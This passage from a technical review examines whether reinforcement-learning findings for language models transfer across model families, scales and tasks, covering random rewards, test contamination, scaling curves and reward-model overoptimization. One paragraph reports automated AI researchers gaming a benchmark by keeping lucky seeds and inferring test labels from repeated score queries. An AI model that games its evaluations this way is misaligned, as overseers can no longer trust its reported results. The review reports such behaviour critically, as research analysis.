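The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts, its pass@1 is 12.5 per cent, but its pass@8 is 77 per cent. A model can thus score poorly on single attempts and still have a high pass@k. Such a model already produces correct answers within a few attempts, and training could make them more frequent.

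The experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three mathematics tests and eight logic tests. The models trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems before the mathematics tests, and on synthetic puzzles from the SynLogic collection before the logic tests. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Wu and colleagues used pass@k to rate each model's alignment with each test as strong or weak. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. Operation and Counterfactual are parts of KOR-Bench, a test designed so that prior knowledge helps little, and BBH is a mixed collection of reasoning tasks.

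| Model | Test | Alignment | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH-500 | strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen | Operation | strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen | Counterfactual | strong | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen | BBH | weak | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen | SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama | MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
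| Llama | Operation | strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama | Counterfactual | strong | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama | SynLogic | weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

Correct rewards raised the score in all 22 combinations of model and test. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 62.4 points, so the direction of the effect carried over but its size did not. Random rewards raised the score in all seven combinations with strong alignment. In the fifteen with weak alignment, the score rose in three, fell in ten and did not change in two.

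The hypothesis predicted these results fairly well, and better than ordinary accuracy would have. Qwen gained on Counterfactual, where it started at 17.2 per cent, but lost 12.5 points on BBH, where it started at 45.2 per cent. Still, the counts overstate the fit. Llama's gain on Counterfactual is only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, and Qwen's gain of 8.7 points on SynLogic is in the wrong category. The paper also sorts the combinations into strong and weak without stating a cut-off, so it is hard for anyone else to classify a new model in advance.

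The same split between mathematics and logic puzzles appeared for two other surprising claims about reward training. After training on one selected problem, Qwen scored 65.2 on MATH-500, close to the 71.0 it reached with the full set. On SynLogic, training on one puzzle left it at 0.8, against 42.6 with the full set. Training that only penalised wrong answers brought Qwen to 68.7 on MATH-500 but left it at 1.5 on SynLogic. A developer who had tested these methods only on mathematics would have had good reason to recommend them for logic puzzles too.

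The comparison between families is weaker because the models started at different stages of training. The Qwen model was a base model, while the Llama model had already been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and answer in the expected form. A base model can improve just by learning that form. Rewarding only the format added 14.5 points to Qwen's score on MATH-500 and lowered Llama's by 1.0. The difference in starting stage may therefore explain part of the contrast between families. It can hardly explain all of it, because Shao and colleagues also tested base models from Llama and OLMo, and these did not benefit from random rewards either. The study's best evidence is its comparisons of one model on different tests, which avoid this problem.

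### Leaked test questions

Qwen may also have gained because it had already seen the test problems, as Tu and colleagues' results with truncated problems suggested. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, giving models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a more recent test, neither model completed any problems. If Qwen has memorised the answers, random rewards might only make it more likely to reproduce them.

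To test this, the team wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have seen before, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with different rewards. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. The team reasoned that if mathematical strength explained the gains on MATH-500, random rewards should have worked on the new problems too. They concluded that the gains came from contamination, meaning that the training data contained test questions.

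This argument rules out less than intended, because a model can be good at mathematics in general but bad at long calculations with awkward fractions, and Qwen's accuracy on these fell as the number of steps grew. *Mirage or Method?* hypothesizes that the effect depends on the model's ability at the particular task, so the experiment would be evidence against that hypothesis only if the untrained model often solved these calculations within a few attempts.

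Random rewards can raise scores even when the questions have not leaked. *Mirage or Method?* applied the same truncated-question test to Operation and Counterfactual, and neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any question exactly. Random rewards still added 26.4 points to Qwen's score on Operation and 8.8 to Llama's. Leaked questions may well have enlarged the effect on MATH-500, whose questions Qwen has almost certainly memorized. The size of a Qwen2.5 model's gain on that test is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a method improves reasoning.

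### Low starting scores

The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak and colleagues' complaint about understated starting scores, mentioned earlier, applies here because of the chat template, a fixed set of markers placed around each question to show who is speaking. Chat models are trained with these markers, but base models have not learned to expect them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the official template sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of Qwen base models before reward-based training. When the team repeated the experiments of Shao and colleagues, much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to what it could score without the template.

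The choice of prompt can matter almost as much as the training. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could raise the untrained model's score substantially. A follow-up by the same group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt gave a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 over the default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, as the figures in the original paper are, the irrelevant prompt raised the score nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

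An understated starting score threatens internal validity and can also be mistaken for a difference between model families. An instruction-tuned Llama model already handles the template, so a method that mostly fixes problems with the template will seem to work on Qwen and fail on Llama. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also reports the untrained model's score without the template, to give a fairer starting point. This correction also affects the gains reported in studies that use correct rewards, because those gains are measured from the same low scores.

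### Two checkpoints of one model

Models from different families differ in training text, architecture and behaviour all at once. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided this problem by comparing checkpoints, the saved states of one model at different moments in its training. Their model, OLMo-2-7B, was trained first on about 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text, and then on a smaller, curated mixture with more material relevant to particular tasks, a stage known as mid-training. They took one checkpoint from the end of the first stage and another from 5 billion tokens into the second. The later checkpoint had been trained on about 0.13 per cent more text than the earlier one.

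They had each checkpoint answer synthetic school arithmetic problems, assigned random rewards to the answers once, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. This rules out the explanation that Chen and colleagues favour, because the same number of wrong answers were rewarded by chance for both checkpoints. Each combination had 16 runs of 500 updates. Scores are in per cent and gains in percentage points.

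| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Best final score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, but how much more depends greatly on whether one compares the best runs or the averages. When it was trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, its best run gained 66.5 points, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5. That one run accounted for nearly all of the total gain, and the other fifteen averaged about 0.4 points. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because the fifteen runs other than the best still gained nearly 12 points on average.

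Mao and colleagues call what they are measuring reachability, and define it as

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\ \mathbb E_U\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $J$ is the score on the task, $B$ is the training budget, $\mathfrak A$ is the set of permitted training procedures, and $U$ is the randomness of a run. The formula takes the best procedure but averages over its runs, so a lucky run does not estimate reachability. Picking out the lucky run also requires the correct answers, which the random rewards were meant to exclude.

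In the paper's most striking example, two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5 per cent on the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent. Checkpoints with equal scores can therefore improve by very different amounts. A developer can't use these best runs to estimate the gain to expect from either checkpoint, because that requires an average across runs.

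After 34 billion tokens of text, correct and random rewards both added about half a point on average. At the end of the first stage, where the average starting score was 2.5, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, with the gain coming from four of the eight runs. Mao and colleagues describe these as successive stages of development, but the effect of random rewards varied widely within the last stage. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

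In another of their experiments with random rewards, they replaced the questions with random tokens, leaving no problem to solve, and trained a mid-training checkpoint that started at 20.5 per cent. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, some runs reached as much as 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The instruction evidently triggers a way of working that the model already has, and updates from random rewards can strengthen it.

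### Measuring the similarity beforehand

In these experiments, whether a result carried over to another model depended on what that base model could already do on the particular task and whether its strongest habits there were good ones. Model family was only a rough guide to this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B needed opposite changes, and family also failed as a guide between OLMo checkpoints with identical architecture and size. A model's starting score was no better a guide than its family.

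A developer can measure much of this before training. Sampling a few dozen answers per problem from the target's base model gives its pass@k, and sorting the answers by style shows whether the most common approach is also the most accurate. This takes much less compute than a training run. If the developer separates the results by kind of task, those kinds can also serve as the groups for reweighting an effect to the target's mix of tasks.

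But pass@k can mislead. On questions with four options, a model that guesses blindly has a pass@16 of 99 per cent. On leaked questions, a high value may reflect memorized answers. No one has yet established a value of pass@k above which random rewards, or training on a single example, will work. The OLMo pair shows that a score on single attempts can miss the relevant difference altogether. Reachability would capture it, but measuring reachability by definition requires training the model, at least in a short trial with several seeds.

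The requirements are milder for predicting only whether *correct* rewards will help. In *Mirage or Method?*, correct rewards improved both models' scores on all eleven tests, including where the model began near zero. But a model that has learned too little gains almost nothing even from correct rewards, as happened with the early OLMo checkpoints.

Shao and colleagues suggest a useful control for new methods that are said to need less data or less accurate rewards, which is to train the same model with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. If a new method raises a Qwen model's score by 20 points and random rewards raise it by 20 as well, there is not yet any reason to expect the method to improve a Llama model.

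## From small training runs to large and production models

Developers who stay within one model family still have to guess how a longer run or a larger model will perform. Reward training for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised processor running for one hour). Developers would like to compare methods without repeating such runs, by trying each method briefly and calculating how a longer run would turn out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out when this works.

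### A curve with a ceiling

They describe a run by an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens out:

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the average share of correct answers after an amount of computing $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the run would approach if it continued indefinitely. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the amount of computing needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve climbs. The last fraction is the share of the possible gain achieved so far.

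To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 problems from a training set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer each one 16 times. They ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score climbs fast and doesn't yet follow the curve. Then they fitted the curve to the early part of a run, continued the training, and compared the later scores with the prediction.

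The largest test used a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run stayed close to that curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Fitting the curve to the whole run gave a ceiling of 0.655. The difference of 0.01 could be due to chance, since the ceilings from three repetitions of a smaller run varied by up to 0.015. The second test used Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta. Its run followed a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

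These predictions are less impressive than the amounts of computing suggest. With the published values for the 8-billion-parameter run ($C_{\mathrm{mid}}=10{,}909$ and $B=1.70$), the share of the gain achieved by 50,000 GPU-hours is

$$\frac{1}{1+(10{,}909/50{,}000)^{1.70}}\approx 0.93$$

and by 100,000 it is 0.98. The second half of the run had only about 5 per cent of the gain left to add. For Scout the share rose from 0.90 to 0.98. Both tests mainly confirm that a curve which has begun to flatten goes on flattening.

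Even so, a power law, the usual formula for the first stage of training, would have given a poor forecast. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually answer everything correctly. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this to 0.74, while the sigmoid still gave 0.645. They cite this comparison as a reason for choosing the sigmoid, so the 100,000-hour run is not a wholly independent test of that choice.

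### Ceiling and speed

The curve shows whether a change raises the ceiling or only helps a run reach the same ceiling sooner. The table gives the fitted values for four runs of the team's final recipe, with the last column calculated from the formula. The batch is the number of answers used for each update.

| Run | $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ | Ceiling $A$ | Share of gain by 8,000 GPU-hours |
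|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters, batch of 768) | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 90% |
| Longer answers allowed | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 34% |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 37% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 74% |

A developer who compared scores after 8,000 GPU-hours would reject both longer answers and larger batches, although both lead to higher scores with more training. The amount of training is an effect modifier that reverses the direction of the effect. Comparing the fitted ceilings avoids this mistake if the slower run has gone far enough to estimate its ceiling.

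The loss function, which turns rewards into parameter changes, also affected the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The order of the problems, penalties for long answers, and how rewards were averaged or rescaled mostly affected the speed.

This division depends on the rest of the training set-up. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time. Reversing the precision change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, although the extra precision had raised it by 0.09 under the earlier recipe. The extra precision helped again on Scout, so the finding that it raises the ceiling carried over to a larger model, but not to a better recipe on the smaller model.

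The formula also works only if training stays stable. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit and were cut off. A sigmoid can only rise towards its ceiling, so fitting one to the early scores could not have predicted the instability. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of answers cut off, because runs in which it reached 10 to 15 per cent typically deteriorated.

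All these tests use the early part of a training run to predict the later part of the same run, with the same model and data. The curve for the 8-billion-parameter model does not give Scout's ceiling, which the team learned only by training Scout for 16,000 GPU-hours. They leave a law that covers different model sizes to future work. Extrapolating a curve therefore avoids the assumption that a small model can stand in for a large one, but it requires training the large model for part of the run first.

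### Later tests of such curves

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, confirm part of this result and limit the rest. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters twice, once on mathematics alone and once with some coding problems added. To the first 200 steps of each run they fitted the sigmoid and also a log-linear law, which has no ceiling:

$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\mathrm{lin}}\log(C/C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

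Under this law, where $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In 2026, Meta reported gains of this kind in training scores for its model Muse Spark.

Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable, and both fitted very well. Cheng and colleagues then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The mixed run flattened, as the sigmoid predicted, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its performance. At step 200, a developer could not have told from the quality of the fit which curve to trust, even though the curves predict different gains from further training and so affect whether it is worth paying for.

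The predictions held well for mathematics tests and for the average over all tests, but they were unreliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had measured progress on problems held out from the training set. When they trained on mathematics and code together, progress in each subject followed its own curve, but the test problems again resembled those in training. They also noticed that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while scores on the held-out problems were still rising. A curve that accurately predicts progress on one kind of problem can therefore be wrong about the problems a developer cares about.

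Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why both formulas fit. In their simplified model, training changes how often a model chooses each of a fixed set of strategies, and later in training, nothing else changes. They prove that in this later phase, either formula approximates the score over a limited stretch of training, with an error that grows at most with the square of the stretch's length. They measure length by how much the probability of choosing a valid strategy changes. The proof does not guarantee that the formulas remain accurate beyond that stretch.

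Prediction across model sizes has gone further with game-playing agents. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch at Google DeepMind in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They found that the best network size grew as a power of the computing budget, with an exponent of about 0.43, so with ten times the computing, the best network was about 2.7 times as large. They also predicted the best batch size and learning rate from smaller runs and tested the predictions at ten times the computing. The predicted settings scored 32.02 in Starpilot and 63.46 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.76 for the best settings found by a full search.

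The game scores did not extrapolate, so Zheng and colleagues replaced them with an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess. Two agents play the same level separately, the one with the higher score wins, and the rating summarises many such contests. In Craftax, the rating rose by about 224 points with every tenfold increase in computing. It shows which of two agents will usually score higher but not by how much, so it supports claims about direction better than claims about size. Among the smallest Craftax runs, the best network size did not rise steadily with the computing budget, and the team left the smallest budget out of its fits. The researchers doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

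### When more reward means worse answers

These curves rise or level off because they track the reward, or something close to it. If the reward comes from a reward model, its score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) described this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its judgements. They then optimised language models against these imperfect copies and used the gold model to measure how good the answers really were.

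They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true reward, counted from its starting value, followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model prefers, and another for reinforcement learning:

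$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

The $\alpha$ terms represent the benefit of early optimisation, and the $\beta$ terms represent the damage from the reward model's errors, which grows with distance. The true reward peaks where the slope is zero, at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

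The exponential makes the peak hard to predict from a short run. Suppose (the figures are invented) that $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is 0.9 and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is either 0.30 or 0.25. At a distance of 2, the true reward is 1.38 if $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is 0.30 and 1.45 if it is 0.25, a difference that noise could easily hide. But the peak comes at a distance of 7.4 in the first case and 13.5 in the second. A developer who assumed 0.25 when the correct value was 0.30 would keep training long after the answers had begun to get worse.

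Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they can be estimated for a larger one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reduced the decline by combining several reward models. However, experiments with a gold model don't show whether the results carry over to human judgment, because people may disagree with a reward model in different ways than a second reward model does.

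### A method moved to Claude Sonnet 4

Companies also move training methods, as well as predictions, from small models to large ones. Anthropic published one such attempt in 2026. It used fine-tuning on preference data rather than reinforcement learning, so it is evidence about moving methods between scales and only indirectly about reward training.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to label the data. The weak model was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong one was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. The weak model judged which of two chat replies was better, often wrongly, and the strong model had to learn to judge well from these labels. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

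$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{score of the method}-\text{score of the weak model}}{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{score of the weak model}}$$

A value of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, reached 0.97 in five days.

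Anthropic applied a different method, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, calls it the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78. The method first asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and presenting the replies in both orders. It uses the strength of these preferences to estimate where the weak model's labels are probably wrong. It then corrects the labels, trains the strong model on them, and repeats the correction with the trained model's help.

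On Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production data and training system, the best version of the method gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the first stage, where the base model's preferences between replies were too weak on this data to correct many labels. They suspect they asked in the wrong way, since they had the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. If so, the larger model may have had the necessary knowledge, and the method might work with better questions.

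The method needs an untrained model with clear and mostly correct preferences about the replies, and this support factor, in Cartwright's terms, was missing. A developer can test for it on a few hundred production examples before training. A similar problem had already appeared with the small models, where another method from the same search depended heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements. That method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those judgements were much worse.

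It is harder to say how much of the effect disappeared, because the 0.78 is a share of a gap and the 0.5 is a number of points. On the production data, 0.5 points would be half of the gap if the weak labels and the correct labels led to scores 1 point apart, but a fortieth if the scores were 20 points apart. The result shows no reliable gain on Sonnet 4, but we can't tell how much the effect shrank because the comparison doesn't meet Slough and Tyson's requirement of matching measures.

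The figure of 0.78 may also be too high for the small models. The automated researchers could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data helped choose the methods. Some tried many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring one, and some worked out test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating, and it tested two methods on new kinds of data. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But Anthropic tried only one idea on Sonnet 4, so nobody knows whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better there.

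### Methods that held on larger models

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, had more success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 devise methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, flattering agreement with users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The copies saw their methods' scores on three to five tests of each behaviour, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

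The team then applied one method for each of the ten behaviours to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. All ten methods reduced the bad behaviour there too, on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. Four of the ten moves also changed the model family. These included the largest move, which tested a method for reducing power-seeking and went from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to a 14-billion-parameter Phi model (from Microsoft). The largest move within a family was from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one.

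Ten successes in ten attempts are good evidence that the direction of the effect holds across models of this kind, but weaker evidence about its size. The team had picked the leading method with the best score on the unseen test, so that test was no longer strictly held out. Picking methods this way favours those that were lucky on the small model, and part of any shrinkage in the effect on the large one could be due to that luck not repeating. The team also tested the models with Petri, a program that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, whose scores had played no part in choosing the methods. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, at both model sizes.

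It isn't certain why these methods carried over and the earlier one did not. The August study used the same measure for the small and the large model, whereas the move to Sonnet 4 changed the data, the measure and the training system. The automated researchers also had to improve results on several tests at once, and Chen and colleagues found that a search on a single test did not produce a method that generalised. The search behind the 0.78 method had used a single kind of data. Most of the August methods trained a model on material drawn from its own answers, which a larger model can also supply. But no experiment has varied these differences one at a time, and 14 billion parameters is still small for a commercial model. Anthropic does not publish the size of Sonnet 4, so nobody outside the company can compare the two increases in model size.

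In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours on an early checkpoint of a stronger production model, Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's usual alignment training. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This result was not a transfer, because the search ran on the target model itself, so there was no need to argue that a smaller model resembled it. However, Petri scores guided the search, so they were no longer an independent test of the outcome.

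Such a search is practical when one attempt takes little more than an hour, but not when it takes 100,000 GPU-hours. The result also applies only to the checkpoint at the end of the search. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

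## From the trained task to other tasks

Developers do much of their reward training on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and hope that the model will improve at other things as well, such as legal advice or conversation. Some experiments suggest that the gains spread to almost every task, and others that they hardly leave the subject of the training. (These are gains in ability. Whether good conduct or reward hacking spreads to new tasks is a separate question.)

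### Eighteen released models

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 18 open reward-trained models whose developers had disclosed the training data and compared each with the model it started from. They used four tests of mathematics, seven of programming and five of what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

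Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domain, and six improved outside it. Two Qwen coding models from one project, Absolute Zero, gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in their own domain, and without them the average change there is −0.2 points. The smaller of the two went from 0.5 to 76.8 per cent on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. A coding model that fails nearly all of these before training is probably not giving its answers in the form the test expects, so this is another case of the problem with low starting scores. The larger model rose from 5.2 to 40.1 per cent on medical exam questions after training on code alone.

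It's hard to say what caused any of these changes. The developers used different algorithms, settings and data, and several trained on more than one domain at once. Comparing a released model with its starting point measures the effect of everything its developer did in between. If the coding models transfer better than the mathematics models, the reason could be the subject, the algorithm or the skill of the team.

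### One base model, three subjects

Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1. They trained three copies with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain, and kept the other settings the same. The copies differ only in their training problems and in chance, since there was one run per domain, so differences between them are much better evidence of the domain's effect. However, the evidence comes from one small model.

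The table gives the change in percentage points from the starting model, calculated from the published scores and counting each test equally.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Code | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Hu and colleagues weight the tests by their number of questions, which gives the mathematics copy a gain of 3.1 points in mathematics and a loss of 1.8 elsewhere. They conclude that gains carry over between domains with similar patterns of reasoning. To measure the similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve a sample of tasks, and a second model labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared the domains by the Jeffreys divergence,

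$$J(P,Q)=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of step type $i$ in the two domains. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. However, swapping $P$ and $Q$ leaves the result unchanged, while the transfer went mostly one way. Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on code did not help with mathematics. Similarity of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

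Most of the losses on knowledge come from one financial test, FinBench, on which all three copies lost between 5 and 11 points. On the other four tests, the mathematics copy's average does not change and the code copy's rises slightly. On LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, no copy's score changed by more than half a point. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the training did not help in law than that it did harm.

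The copy trained on knowledge did worst in its own domain, although its average reward rose by 71 per cent during training. Its training questions came from many subjects, while the tests covered medicine, law and finance. The label "knowledge-intensive" covers roughly everything except mathematics and code, so sharing it gives little reason to expect transfer between two tasks.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between the change in mathematics and the change elsewhere is about 5 points for both models. But for a claim about whether training helps or harms performance on other tasks, it matters more that scores outside mathematics rose for Llama and fell for the earlier model. On medical exam questions, Llama's score rose from 20.1 to 53.5 per cent. Mathematics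 problems can hardly have taught it medicine, so it presumably had the knowledge already, and training changed how it answered.

### Prompts and rewards taken separately

Training for mathematics usually uses different prompts from training for conversation, and its reward comes from a checking program instead of a reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward source separately. They drew 5,000 prompts each from competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, and ordinary chat. The mathematics and web questions had reference answers, so either a checker or a reward model could score the replies. The chat prompts had none, so only a reward model could be used. Every run used the same algorithm.

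The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, and the team repeated four of the runs on Qwen3-8B-Base and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HumanEval is a programming test. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the tested model's reply to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. All scores are percentages.

| Training | MATH-500, Qwen 4B | HumanEval, Qwen 4B | AlpacaEval, Qwen 4B | MATH-500, Llama | HumanEval, Llama | AlpacaEval, Llama |
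|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 43.6 | 54.9 | 20.8 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 46.8 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 47.8 | 56.1 | 29.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 35.1 |

Chat training nearly matched mathematics training at mathematics, though only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training with the checker kept a small lead on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3 per cent on recent AIME papers against 11.7 per cent for chat training. Transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker. Qwen models trained with a checker improved at conversation but remained far below the chat-trained ones, and the Llama model barely improved. Both the prompts and the reward matter here, because replacing the checker with the reward model on web questions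 raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.1 to 47.8, still well short of the 61.2 from chat training. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same pattern.

The direction of this asymmetry is better established than its size. When Yin and colleagues had a different model judge the AlpacaEval replies, chat training still scored higher, but its lead over training on mathematics with a checker fell from 31 points to 13. The experiments cover only single replies without an extended reasoning mode, so they do not show what happens to agents.

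Yin and colleagues suggest that training on chat improves mathematics because a good reward model already favours correct and well-reasoned answers. Another possible explanation is that the Qwen models needed very little training. After a thousand chat prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 76.4 per cent on MATH-500 and 83.5 on HumanEval, close to or above its scores after five thousand, while its conversation scores kept rising with more prompts. None of the runs used random rewards, the control that Shao and colleagues recommend, so we can't tell how much of the mathematical gain required an informative reward.

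The gains in code look especially suspect. Qwen gained 24 points, while Llama, which had already been instruction-tuned, gained less than 2. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model often wrote line breaks in its programs as literal characters, and converting these raised its MBPP score from 9.8 to 43.1 per cent without any training. Yin and colleagues applied that correction before comparing scores, but a model that makes such mistakes may well make others. The gains in mathematics are harder to attribute to formatting. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH-500 and found that faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 per cent of answers to about 20, while faulty formatting had affected only 1.8 per cent before training.

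### Agents in unfamiliar environments

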